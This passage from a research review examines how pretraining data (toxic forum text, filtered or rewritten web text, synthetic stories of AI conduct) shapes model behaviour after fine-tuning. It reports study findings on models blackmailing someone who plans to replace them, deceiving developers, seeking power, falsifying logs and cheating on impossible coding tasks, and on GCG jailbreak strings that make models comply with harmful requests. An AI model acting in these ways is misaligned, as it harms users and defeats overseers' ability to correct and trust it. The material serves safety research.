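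The second method is inference-time intervention, a form of steering. It finds the direction for toxicity in selected attention heads and shifts their activations away from it as the model writes. Li and colleagues steered 30 heads at three strengths. At the highest strength, the ToxiGen score fell to 19.8 for the clean model and to 2.6 for the model pretrained with added toxic text.

However, the same steering strength did more damage to the model with toxic text. Its loss on web text rose from 2.62 to 3.23, while the clean model's rose from 2.60 to 2.88. A fairer comparison is at similar loss, with medium steering for the model with toxic text (2.85) and strong steering for the clean one (2.88). The model with toxic text is then still much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8), but slightly more toxic on *RealToxicityPrompts* (14.3 against 13.3). The steering advantage therefore depends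 heavily on the prompts.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the attack worked on 80 per cent of 200 requests for the clean model and 82 per cent for the model pretrained on toxic text as well. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46 and 38.5 per cent. The 7.5-point gap between the steered models is about one and a half times its standard error, so it may be due to chance.

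These results support the idea that toxic text gives a model a more usable representation of toxicity. They are weaker evidence about post-training, because steering leaves the model's weights unchanged and its original behaviour returns when the steering stops. The SFT and DPO scores are the main evidence on whether the effects of pretraining text survive further training.

### Other explanations for the reversal

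4chan posts are not only more toxic than C4 but also more informal, more conversational and fuller of slang. A model trained on billions of tokens of them may learn a "4chan style" that is easy to tell apart from ordinary web text. DPO may then reduce toxicity by pushing the model away from the whole style. Adding an equal amount of harmless forum chat to C4 would have tested this, but the study had no such control.

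The choice of source also limits how far the result applies to filtering. Developers usually have to decide how to filter web pages of mixed quality, not a dedicated collection of abuse. The smallest dose of 4chan text was 5 per cent, whereas Perspective scored only 2.3 per cent of documents in unfiltered C4 above 0.95. Li and colleagues call their highest dose exaggerated and advise developers to find the right amount by experiment.

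The study's use of Perspective to judge toxicity is another weakness. Perspective played no part in building the corpora, so the same classifier did not serve as both filter and judge. But *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 241 papers that use or study the tool, reports that it systematically misses implicit hate speech, the kind ToxiGen was designed around. If DPO taught a model to avoid slurs but not hostile insinuations, Perspective would overstate the improvement, and the error could be larger for a model that initially used more slurs. Li and colleagues reported no human ratings that could show whether this happened.

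Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without issuing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues recount that when other researchers rescored *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. The number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49 per cent. Such changes affect comparisons between studies more than comparisons between models scored at the same time. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes on 31 December 2026, so any later replication will need a different toxicity classifier.

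### Keeping only safe text, or rewriting the rest

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) also found that removing harmful text can backfire, but they tested rewriting it as an alternative to leaving it in. They rated web text for harm on a scale from 0 (safe) to 5 and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data. One version kept only text scored 0. Another added text scored 1 to 3 after a language model had rewritten it to explain the context and the harm. In one example, a page about postcards of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

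For text with scores of 4 and 5, they generated dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned such dialogues into educational articles about ethics. The complete method also inserted a warning tag into harmful passages during pretraining. A search procedure could then avoid continuations that made the tag likely.

They measure the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or prompts for which the model produces harmful content. This differs from measuring toxic generation, because polite instructions for committing fraud would count as a successful attack but get a low toxicity score from Perspective.

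Before any tuning, the standard model had an attack success rate of 44 per cent and the safety-pretrained model 11 per cent. Maini and colleagues then tuned both on general conversations and examples of safe behaviour, and both rates fell to nearly zero. This instruction tuning had masked the corpus effect, which reappeared after further training on school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. The standard model's rate rose steeply, while the safety-pretrained model's rose only a little.

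They compared the individual changes to the corpus only after this mathematics training. From the third row on, each row adds one ingredient to the row above it.

| Pretraining corpus | Attack success rate after instruction tuning and mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Raw text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |

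Training only on safe text made the final model 5 points worse than training on raw text. Maini and colleagues argue that this is because a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. General weakness is unlikely to explain the gap, since the two models averaged 42.7 and 42.8 per cent on standard benchmarks. Adding the rewritten text lowered the rate by 10 points, to below the rate for raw text. The later gains are weaker evidence of the effect of ordinary web content, because refusal dialogues are essentially post-training data moved into pretraining.

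The safe-only result may be a second case of reversal, but the base-model score needed to confirm this is missing. The 44 and 11 per cent figures compare raw text with the safety-pretrained model, not the safe-only one. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), a group that includes several of the same researchers, tested a safe-only base model in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* It was the least safe of four models, but the other three had all received rewritten text and refusals at some stage of pretraining, so none had trained on raw text alone. Safe-only pretraining may therefore have been worse than raw text from the start, or only after tuning.

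### Related tests in 2026

No study appears to have directly replicated the DPO result. The closest studies from 2026 test parts of the argument with other kinds of content, and their results conflict on whether filtering makes a model harder to align.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering individual tokens out of pretraining data can make alignment easier. They removed medical content from the pretraining text of 1.8-billion-parameter models, tuned the models to chat, and then trained them to refuse medical questions while still answering ordinary ones. When they removed individual medical tokens, the model refused new medical questions twice as often as a model pretrained on unfiltered text, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. When they removed whole documents, the model refused ordinary questions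 almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford see no conflict with the findings on toxicity. A model that has never been trained on medical terms can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar, but this doesn't work for toxic text, which mostly consists of familiar words in hostile combinations. Their filtered models support this explanation, because they could tell medical from non-medical text nearly as well as the unfiltered model but struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. If Rathi and Radford are right, exposure during pretraining helps with diffuse qualities such as toxicity but not with whole fields of knowledge. Their poor result with document filtering, which is how developers usually filter for toxicity, also agrees with the findings of Maini and colleagues.

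The evidence for rewriting is more mixed. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues released, with a model that had ordinary pretraining and safety tuning. Both almost never complied with direct harmful requests, but it was easy to make both comply by optimising the prompt or by writing the first words of a compliant answer for them. The models differed in post-training as well as in their corpora, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rewriting.

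The same researchers built a controlled test in which models with 135 million parameters learned which compounds cause which health outcomes. Text counted as harmful only if it started from an injury and named a compound that would cause it. After SFT, all the models refused direct requests for this information. When the researchers supplied the start of an answer, the model trained without the harmful text still gave the information 30.6 per cent of the time, evidently because it could infer the harmful statements from harmless ones about side effects. The model trained on rewritten text gave it more often, 43.0 per cent of the time. Removing every mention of an unsafe outcome brought the rate close to zero but cut accuracy on safe questions from 73 to 54 per cent.

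*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), which measured social bias in very small models during pretraining, also found that rewriting toxic text worked less well than removing it. Deleting the 3.4 per cent of sentences that were toxic or hateful reduced bias significantly, but having a larger model rewrite them reduced it surprisingly little. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences did not reduce bias as much. Longpre and colleagues lacked this kind of control. The rewrites aimed to preserve each sentence's meaning, whereas Maini and colleagues' rewrites added explanations of why the content was harmful. The explanations may be what helps, but no study has compared the two styles under the same conditions.

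The evidence agrees best on recognition. Li, Tang and colleagues inserted a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after every hundred words or so of pretraining text and again in the SFT data. They compared this model with one trained on such verdicts only in SFT. After tuning, the first model identified 91.2 per cent of unsafe responses and the second 80.4 per cent, though the first also produced slightly more false alarms. As in the earlier classification experiments, fine-tuning on the skill did not make up for leaving it out of pretraining.

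The benefits of exposure to toxic text in pretraining may shrink with scale, because larger models may depend less on the pretraining corpus to learn what toxic or unsafe text looks like. Li, Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters. The models that saw verdicts only in SFT improved rapidly with size, although they never quite caught up with the others. Li, Chen and colleagues provide little evidence about the effect of scale, since they trained their models on less than 1/200 as many tokens as Olmo 3. They also used only SFT and DPO in post-training, and Maini and colleagues used only SFT, so neither study tested whether the effects of toxic pretraining text survive reinforcement learning.

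## Text about AI conduct in pretraining, then alignment training

Web text includes a lot about AI, from stories of murderous computers to research papers on how AI systems might deceive their developers. A model trained on this text may act like the AIs described there when told that it is an AI assistant. Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown.

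Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models on corpora that differed in their text about AI, then gave all the models the same SFT and DPO. Like the 4chan experiment, the study measures a corpus effect before and after post-training, but its models are about seven times larger, and it examines the choices a model makes when told it is an AI.

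### Four corpora and a two-choice test

Tice and colleagues trained four main models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of web text. Midtraining added 50 billion tokens of long documents, higher-quality text and multiple-choice questions. They left this data unfiltered for one model and used a blocklist to remove most text about AI for another. The other two models used the unfiltered data plus about 1 per cent synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

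The blocklist removed any document that contained one of 221 terms, such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "RLHF". It also removed documents that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills" or "dangerous". These rules flagged 9.3 per cent of pretraining documents and 7.9 per cent of midtraining documents. Both figures overstate how much of the corpus was about misaligned AI. For example, one flagged podcast passage was mostly an advertisement for a course on professional networking. The researchers accepted such errors because they wanted to catch nearly every negative portrayal of AI. They replaced the flagged documents with repeats from the rest of the corpus, so the filtered model trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

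A language model wrote the 4,174 questions used to measure behaviour. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, an aligned one and a misaligned one that would gain the AI something useful, such as power or its own survival. In one question, an AI designing its successor can give the successor the goals its developers specified, or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The score is the share of misaligned choices, averaged over eight versions of the prompt. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

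For 2,671 of these questions, which were based on articles and podcasts about AI safety, the researchers also generated matching documents for the corpus, such as news articles, research papers and film summaries. In each document, an AI in a similar situation makes the good or the bad choice, and the text explains why it avoided the alternative. Each question had, on average, about 2,800 documents showing the good choice and about 2,800 showing the bad one. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether an effect extends beyond the situations in the corpus.

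On the article questions, the unfiltered base model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time, the filtered model 31 per cent, the model with bad examples 51 per cent and the model with good examples 9 per cent. On the textbook questions, the rates were 40 per cent for the unfiltered model, 22 per cent for the filtered model, 40 per cent with bad examples and 6 per cent with good ones. Filtering and good examples therefore had effects beyond the situations in the documents, but bad examples did not. Guessing would also produce a rate of about 51 per cent, so the model with bad examples showed no clear preference for misaligned actions on the article questions.

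### What survived SFT and DPO

All the models then went through SFT on about 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 270,000 pairs of answers, with data from the Olmo 3 project. Tice and colleagues tested the tuned models with several system prompts, which are instructions that precede a conversation. The table shows the share of misaligned choices on the article questions. The last row shows an extra model whose training combined filtering with good examples.

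| Pretraining corpus | Base model | Tuned, no system prompt | Tuned, "You are an AI assistant" | Tuned, "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Unfiltered, with bad examples | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Unfiltered, with good examples | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Filtered, with good examples | 4.2% | 15.6% | 10.6% | 7.3% |

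The effect of good examples in pretraining weakened after post-training but remained large. With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, the tuned model that had seen these examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered model. The gap between the two was 35.5 percentage points before post-training (odds ratio 8.0). Afterwards it was 24.2 points with this prompt (odds ratio 4.9) and 21.7 points with no system prompt (odds ratio 3.5).

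Filtering had a smaller effect, and how much of it survived depended on the prompt. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models was 13.8 points before post-training. After post-training, it was 4.1 points with no system prompt and 9.6 points with a prompt identifying the model as an AI assistant. That prompt is the closest match to the base-model test, which also began by identifying the model as an AI. Filtering added little once the corpus contained good examples. The filtered version was then 2.4 points worse with no system prompt and about 2 points better with the other two prompts.

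Tuning reversed the effect of bad examples. The base model pretrained on them was 6 points more misaligned than the unfiltered one, but after tuning it was 8 to 14 points less misaligned, depending on the prompt. On the textbook questions, bad examples had made no difference to the base model, but the tuned model was 10 to 20 points less misaligned. Tice and colleagues suggest that the same process may have made models pretrained on 4chan text less toxic after DPO.

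Post-training did little to reduce misalignment in the other models. The filtered model's rate barely changed, and the rate for the model with good examples rose from 9.2 to 13.2 per cent with no system prompt. Tice and colleagues attribute this to their tuning data. Its safety examples dealt mostly with toxicity and dangerous user requests, while the test was about deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the pretraining corpus's effect would survive post-training that targeted those behaviours.

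Results from other open models suggest that a developer can get similarly low rates without special documents. On the same questions with no system prompt, the finished 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model chose the misaligned action 15 per cent of the time, and its predecessor, Olmo 2, chose it 17 per cent of the time. With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, Olmo 2's rate was 8 per cent, slightly lower than the rate for the model with good examples. These models differ from the experimental ones in many ways, so the comparison can't establish which part of their training caused the low rates.

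### Adding the documents late

Pretraining a model from scratch is expensive, so Tice and colleagues also tried adding the synthetic documents to a model that had already finished ordinary pretraining. They added some during midtraining, the last 9 per cent of base-model training, and others in a short extra stage after it. These late versions used about 500 million synthetic tokens, less than a tenth as many as the versions trained on synthetic documents throughout.

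| Synthetic documents | When the model saw them | Base model | Tuned, no system prompt | Tuned, "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Good examples | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Good examples | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Good examples | After midtraining | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Bad examples | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
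| Bad examples | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Bad examples | After midtraining | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

Documents added later in training changed the base model more, but more of that change disappeared in post-training. Good examples added after midtraining almost eliminated misaligned choices in the base model, but with no system prompt, the rate rose to 15 per cent after SFT and DPO. A base-model score can therefore be a poor guide to which intervention will last. Even so, the late good examples did nearly as well in the end as ten times as many spread over the whole of pretraining, which makes late insertion more efficient for a developer.

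The reversal did not occur when the model saw the bad examples late. After tuning, that model was still about 10 points more misaligned than the unfiltered one. The reversal therefore depends on something particular to the model that saw bad examples throughout. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure might have made misalignment easier for post-training to target, but the much larger number of documents could also be responsible.

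Chance could also explain the low rate of misaligned choices after tuning. Tice and colleagues trained one model per corpus, and their error bars reflect differences between prompts, not between training runs. The rate for the model with bad examples throughout had also dropped sharply and unexpectedly early in midtraining, even though the proportion of bad examples hadn't changed. The researchers found no obvious fault in their set-up that would explain the drop. Whatever caused it may also have contributed to the low rate after tuning.

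### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of the same documents in a setting closer to commercial practice. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the good examples and another on the same amount of the bad ones. A third copy did not get this training.

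All three models then went through SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training because it might have strengthened or obscured the effect of the documents. The three models scored about the same on science and programming tests, so differences in general ability are unlikely to explain differences in conduct.

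On the original two-choice questions, the model trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst, as expected. The gaps between models were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models also chose the aligned action much more often than the earlier models did.

The order did not hold on seven tests of chat behaviour. The tests included compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in conversations based on real ChatGPT traffic, and a scenario where the model could blackmail someone who plans to replace it. On five of the seven, the model with good examples and the model with bad examples scored about the same. The model with good examples did better on blackmail, and the one with bad examples did better on a set of difficult questions about human well-being.

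On every chat test, both models did at least as well as the model trained without extra documents. Training on text about AI misconduct seems to have helped a little, whether the AIs in the text behaved well or badly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment more prominent to the model, so that the AIs' choices in them mattered less.

The last tests were agentic: the model had to carry out a task, not just answer a question. Some checked for secret rule-breaking, and others used impossible coding problems to check for cheating. The model trained on good examples did best on two of these tests, including one on falsifying logs, and worst on another. The three models' average scores across all the agentic tests did not differ significantly.

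### What could explain the difference

The two studies disagree less than they first appear to. On the questions they share, both found that the documents still made a difference after post-training. The effect faded on chat and agentic tests that Tice and colleagues did not run. The smaller gaps on the shared questions and the lack of a consistent gap on the other tests may have different causes.

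The training documents mattered on one set of OpenAI's tests but not on another, and the best-supported explanation is that the second set is further from the documents. OpenAI ran every test on the same three models, so neither the models' size nor their training can by itself explain the difference. The tests also differ in format, since only the original questions offer two options. But the gap also shrank on the textbook questions, which have the same format and are only slightly further from the documents.

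Two results from Tice and colleagues also suggest that the effect depends on how closely the training documents match the test. Midtraining on fiction about kind and reliable AIs improved scores on the article questions much less than midtraining on documents that closely matched those questions. The corpora also produced some differences between the base models on a personality questionnaire that measures traits such as narcissism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of them.

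Documents can sometimes affect behaviour far from what they describe, however. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained base versions of Anthropic's Claude models on stories about AIs that behave admirably and on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which states the values Anthropic wants the model to have. Neither was designed around the blackmail test, but after SFT the blackmail rate was 19 per cent, compared with 65 per cent without the documents. These documents described a whole character and the principles behind it, whereas those in OpenAI's test described single choices in particular situations. The content of the documents may therefore determine how far their effect spreads.

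High baseline scores could explain much of why the gap is smaller on the shared questions. In the tuned models of Tice and colleagues, with no system prompt, good examples divided the odds of a misaligned choice by 3.5, and the gap was 22 percentage points. If a better-behaved model made the misaligned choice only 5 per cent of the time, the same reduction in odds would lower its rate to 1.5 per cent, a gap of only 3.5 points. This explanation fits the chat tests less well, because scores on all but one of them rose during reinforcement learning, so the models had room to improve.

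OpenAI's models saw the documents only in midtraining, and earlier exposure might have had a broader effect. Adding documents that late is clearly enough to affect answers to questions close to their subject. After SFT and DPO, the models given good examples only in midtraining still differed by 20 points from those given bad ones, with no system prompt. For behaviour further from the documents' subject, the best evidence on timing comes from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026). They wrote a constitution and had a language model comment on web documents in the first person, from the constitution's point of view. They then added these short reflections to about 10 per cent of the pretraining documents for models with 3 billion parameters.

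One model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining and another only in midtraining. Both were trained on the same text and went through the same SFT, so the comparison avoids the difference in quantity that complicates the late-insertion results of Tice and colleagues. The model with early reflections followed the constitution more closely. It also chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training. The midtraining-only model did no better on these dilemmas than models without reflections. Early insertion's advantage on the dilemmas was about 4 points in a smaller model with less pretraining and 19 points in the larger one.

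The midtraining-only model did at least as well as the model with early reflections on a different kind of safety, resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Late insertion could therefore partly explain why OpenAI found no effect on distant tests. It can't be the full explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues also added their documents after ordinary pretraining.

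The effect of reinforcement learning is harder to assess. As it continued, the scores of OpenAI's baseline model and the model with good examples stayed level or fell slightly on the two-choice questions, so it did not eliminate the documents' effect on those questions. On the chat tests, it changed scores more than the documents did. The researchers conclude that more reinforcement learning outweighed the effect of the documents on distant tests, but all three models had the same kind of reinforcement learning, so a comparison with a different kind of post-training would be more informative.

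Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, made such a comparison with an invented task in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by the rules of a fictional charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and control models on unrelated text. They then tuned the models on examples where following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew lead to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the two conflict.

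When this tuning used SFT, the charter documents raised the rate of charter-following choices by 34 points in a model with 26 billion parameters. When it used reinforcement learning and the model did not write out its reasoning, the increase was only 8 points. When the model did write out its reasoning, reinforcement learning made the increase only slightly smaller. The post-training method can therefore change how much of a midtraining effect survives, though reinforcement learning does not always erase it.

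Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but their training tasks targeted harmlessness, so the rewards favoured much the same conduct as the documents. OpenAI's rewards, by contrast, depended only on correct answers. Geodesic Research, the organisation behind *Alignment Pretraining*, now makes it a central aim to find pretraining methods whose effects last through reinforcement learning for capabilities.

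Scale alone is an unlikely explanation. Baines and colleagues midtrained models with 12 to 110 billion parameters on up to a billion tokens. When the SFT examples were ambiguous, midtraining steered behaviour at every size. It had no effect at any dose they tried in a model with 4 billion parameters. If larger models were harder to influence, one would expect the opposite. Their task is much simpler than OpenAI's chat and agentic tests, though, so scale might still matter in combination with distance.

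The existing data can't separate the effect of adding the documents late from the effect of reinforcement learning for capabilities. Tice and colleagues varied the timing but used no reinforcement learning, while OpenAI used it only on models that had seen the documents late or not at all. Adding the same documents from the start of pretraining, then testing the model before and after reinforcement learning, would help distinguish the two effects. Running OpenAI's chat and agentic tests on Tice and colleagues' models would also help, if models of that size could handle them.

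### Tuning data and the loss of earlier values

The content of post-training also affects what survives, even when the method stays the same. Baines and colleagues trained their largest model on 190 million tokens of charter documents, then used SFT on 8,192 ambiguous examples. The model followed the charter in 90 per cent of test cases. When they replaced 164 of those examples with ones that favoured profit, the rate fell to 13 per cent. The same change in the opposite direction cut a profit-seeking model's rate of profitable choices from 92 to 46 per cent.

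In conversation, the model that had seen the 164 examples still described the charter accurately and said about as often as before that it preferred to follow rules. It had kept the knowledge from midtraining but mostly lost the disposition to act on it. A developer who tested it only by asking about its values would miss the change. These results come mostly from single training runs on an artificial task, but the researchers found a similar sensitivity to conflicting examples across model sizes and amounts of midtraining.

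A corpus effect can also disappear because every model learns the behaviour from the tuning data. In another experiment, the SFT examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. Models learned those five equally well whether or not they had seen the charter documents. On the two clauses that the examples left out, the largest model complied 53 per cent of the time if it had seen the documents and 19 per cent if it had not. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the rates were 37 and 26 per cent. Pretraining text may therefore matter most for situations that post-training doesn't cover.

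Two studies of compassion for animals examined what happens when the tuning data is ordinary and isn't designed to oppose the earlier value. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose this value partly because standard post-training does little to address it. They trained Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on about 2,500 synthetic documents that link AI assistants with concern for animals. They then asked the model for advice on matters such as farming and wildlife management, and used another language model to score the answers on criteria such as whether they considered the animals' interests.

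The model trained on documents scored 76.8 per cent, and one trained on compassionate questions and answers scored 40.4 per cent. After tuning on 2,500 ordinary instruction examples, the scores were 47.9 and 41.7 per cent. After 5,000, they were 52.2 and 51.7 per cent, and the difference was no longer significant. This is limited evidence that tuning overrode the effect of the documents, because both models had seen compassionate text and the second improved by 11 points while the first declined. The documents also contained about 27 times as many tokens on compassion as the answers did.

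A better comparison used a control model trained on documents about urban density. The model trained on animal welfare documents showed more compassion towards people than this control, both before and after instruction tuning. So at least one effect of the animal welfare documents survived the kind of tuning that eliminated their advantage in the other comparison.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results differ from those of Tice and colleagues because they added documents to a model that had already gone through instruction tuning. They did use that order when comparing documents with answers. But they also found that SFT greatly reduced compassion in models that started from the base version of Llama, so the order of training can't explain everything. The small number of documents is another possible reason.

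In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested whether the subject of the tuning data matters. They started with a Llama model that had trained on compassion documents and scored 60.2 per cent on an updated version of the animal test. SFT on 5,000 general helpfulness examples lowered its score to 35.7 per cent. After SFT on the same number of coding examples instead, it scored 65.2 per cent, not significantly different from the starting point. This may be because general questions, like the animal test, call for advice and opinions, while coding questions rarely do.

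The protection that coding offered did not extend to reinforcement learning. The score fell to 15.4 per cent with helpfulness prompts and 30.3 per cent with coding prompts, both well below the starting point. The two versions used different reward models, so the subject of the prompts may not explain the whole gap. Brazilek and Tidmarsh earlier found that reinforcement learning left compassion largely intact, even though both studies used a reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score helpfulness. It is therefore too early to say whether SFT or reinforcement learning generally weakens values from midtraining more.

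The drop after helpfulness tuning may also reflect a general decline in answer quality, since the model's score fell from 56 to 22 per cent on control questions about things that plainly can't feel. Seawell and colleagues also didn't put a model trained without compassion documents through the same tuning. Their results therefore show that the compassion score depends heavily on the tuning data, but not how much of the corpus effect was left. In the earlier study, a Llama base model scored only 17 to 20 per cent after ordinary instruction tuning. If the two versions of the test are roughly comparable, a score of 35.7 per cent suggests that some of the effect survived.

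Tuning data can also help preserve what a model learned earlier. Minder and colleagues used SFT answers that followed the same constitution as the reflections they had inserted in pretraining. When they kept the user prompts but replaced these answers with those from the original datasets, the benefits of the reflections shrank. A corpus effect that looks weak after one developer's post-training could therefore be much stronger after another's.

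## Further fine-tuning as a test of what pretraining left behind

Two assistants can refuse the same share of harmful requests and still differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. Researchers can look for such a difference by training both models further on the same data. If post-training removed every effect of their different pretraining corpora, the two models should change in the same way. If they change differently, post-training had only masked the effect. Maini and colleagues found that two models that looked equally safe after instruction tuning diverged after further training on school mathematics.

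Further training of this kind is common. Developers usually follow SFT with DPO or reinforcement learning, and companies that download an open model often fine-tune it on their own data. New training can weaken what a model has already learned, even when the new data is unrelated. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

### Equal scores that don't last equally well

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, applied the design to subject knowledge and instruction following. In one experiment, they pretrained 135-million-parameter models on C4, mixing part of a set of music texts into the corpus for some of them. They then trained each model on the music texts until it stopped improving, so all the models reached nearly the same prediction error on music. Finally, they trained the models on text about chemistry. After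 this stage, the models that had seen more music text in pretraining had forgotten less about music.

Those models had also seen more music text in total, so a second experiment fixed the total and varied only how much of it went into pretraining. Moving music text into pretraining made a model worse at music right after the music stage but better at it after the chemistry stage. A developer who chose between these models by their scores after the music stage would pick one that forgets more. Early exposure also helped when instruction data replaced music or chemistry, and Feng and colleagues saw a similar benefit in models with a billion parameters.

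They explain the result with a linear network of two layers, which is simple enough to allow proofs about what training does. Each task in this model has features of different strengths, and the network learns the strongest first. Some features are shared by all three tasks, which may need different values for them. Others, the specialised features, matter only for the second task. If data from the second task makes up a share α of the pretraining corpus, and a specialised feature has strength β in that data, then its effective strength in pretraining is

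α × β.

The network learns the feature during pretraining only if the product of α and β is above a threshold. If β is 20 and the threshold is 0.1, a share of 1 per cent (α = 0.01) is enough, because 0.01 × 20 is 0.2. Without early exposure, α is zero, so the product is zero however large β is.

In this model, a feature that is absent when the second stage begins stays absent. A network without early exposure can therefore learn the second task only by changing shared features, which the third stage changes again. With early exposure, the network can store some of what it learns in specialised features, which the third stage does not change. The proof shows how such an effect could arise, but real networks are not linear, and their features may not divide cleanly into shared and specialised ones.

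Feng and colleagues used supervised training at every stage and measured prediction error rather than behavior, so their experiments don't show whether the same thing happens to an assistant's refusals under DPO or reinforcement learning.

### Six versions of the last 500 million tokens

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested refusals under both methods. They started from a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, taken after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They made six copies and pretrained each on another 500 million tokens, increasing its pretraining data by about 1 per cent.

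The copies differed only in this final stretch of text. The baseline was trained on educational web pages. Each of the others was trained on web pages chosen by a different filter, mathematical web pages, synthetic educational text, writing about how AI models should behave, or safety text. The safety text consisted of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts, so it was closer to post-training data than to text filtered from ordinary web pages.

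All six models then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which demonstrated refusals. Afterwards, the web-text model refused 89.5 per cent of harmful requests and the safety-text model 88.2 per cent. None of the other five models differed significantly from the safety-text model, and all six scored similarly on instruction following and general knowledge.

Lu and colleagues define two quantities to describe what happened next:

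refusal erosion = refusal rate after SFT − refusal rate after further training

protection = erosion of the web-text model − erosion of the model in question.

DPO on 60,000 general preference pairs lowered the web-text model's refusal rate by 32.2 points and the safety-text model's by 24.0, so the protection from safety text was 8.2 points. The web-text model then refused about 57 per cent of harmful requests and the safety-text model about 64 per cent. This final gap is about 7 points rather than 8.2 because the safety-text model started with a refusal rate 1.3 points lower.

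The two models refused at almost the same rate after SFT, so it hardly matters here whether we compare them in percentage points or odds. The safety-text model's odds of refusing were 0.88 times the other model's after SFT and 1.34 times after DPO. On either scale, the safety-text model went from refusing about as often as the other model, or slightly less often, to refusing clearly more often.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Lu and colleagues rewarded the two models for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both learned the task to about 59 per cent accuracy, but the web-text model's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety-text model's by only 6.1. The experiments with 4chan text and with rewritten web pages stopped at SFT or DPO, so this result is evidence that a hidden effect of the pretraining corpus can also emerge under reinforcement learning with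 verifiable rewards.

The table shows the main comparison and several variations on it. Each figure is the drop in refusal rate, in percentage points, averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

| Model and further training | Web text | Safety text | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, DPO on AI-scored preferences | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |
| OLMo-2, DPO on a smaller set of human votes | 9.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
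| OLMo-2, reinforcement learning on common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 | 10.8 |
| OLMo-2, reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle | 18.2 | 10.5 | 7.7 |
| Pythia, another open model of similar size, DPO on AI-scored preferences | 25.3 | 10.5 | 14.8 |

Each figure averages three post-training runs with different random seeds, but those runs share the same six pretrained models, so the figures don't measure how much the result would vary if training on the last 500 million tokens were rerun. Two other experiments partly address this: the replication on Pythia, and a version of the OLMo experiment in which the model saw the safety text once instead of 2.3 times and kept most of the protection.

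About two-thirds of the 8.2 points comes from one of the three sets of requests, XSTest, which has only 200 harmful prompts. The effects on the other two sets were smaller but in the same direction. Refusals were identified by a crude search for phrases such as "I cannot" near the start of an answer, but a trained classifier gave the same label to 97 to 99 per cent of answers, and the protection measured with it was nearly as large.

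### What the models had in common, and what they didn't

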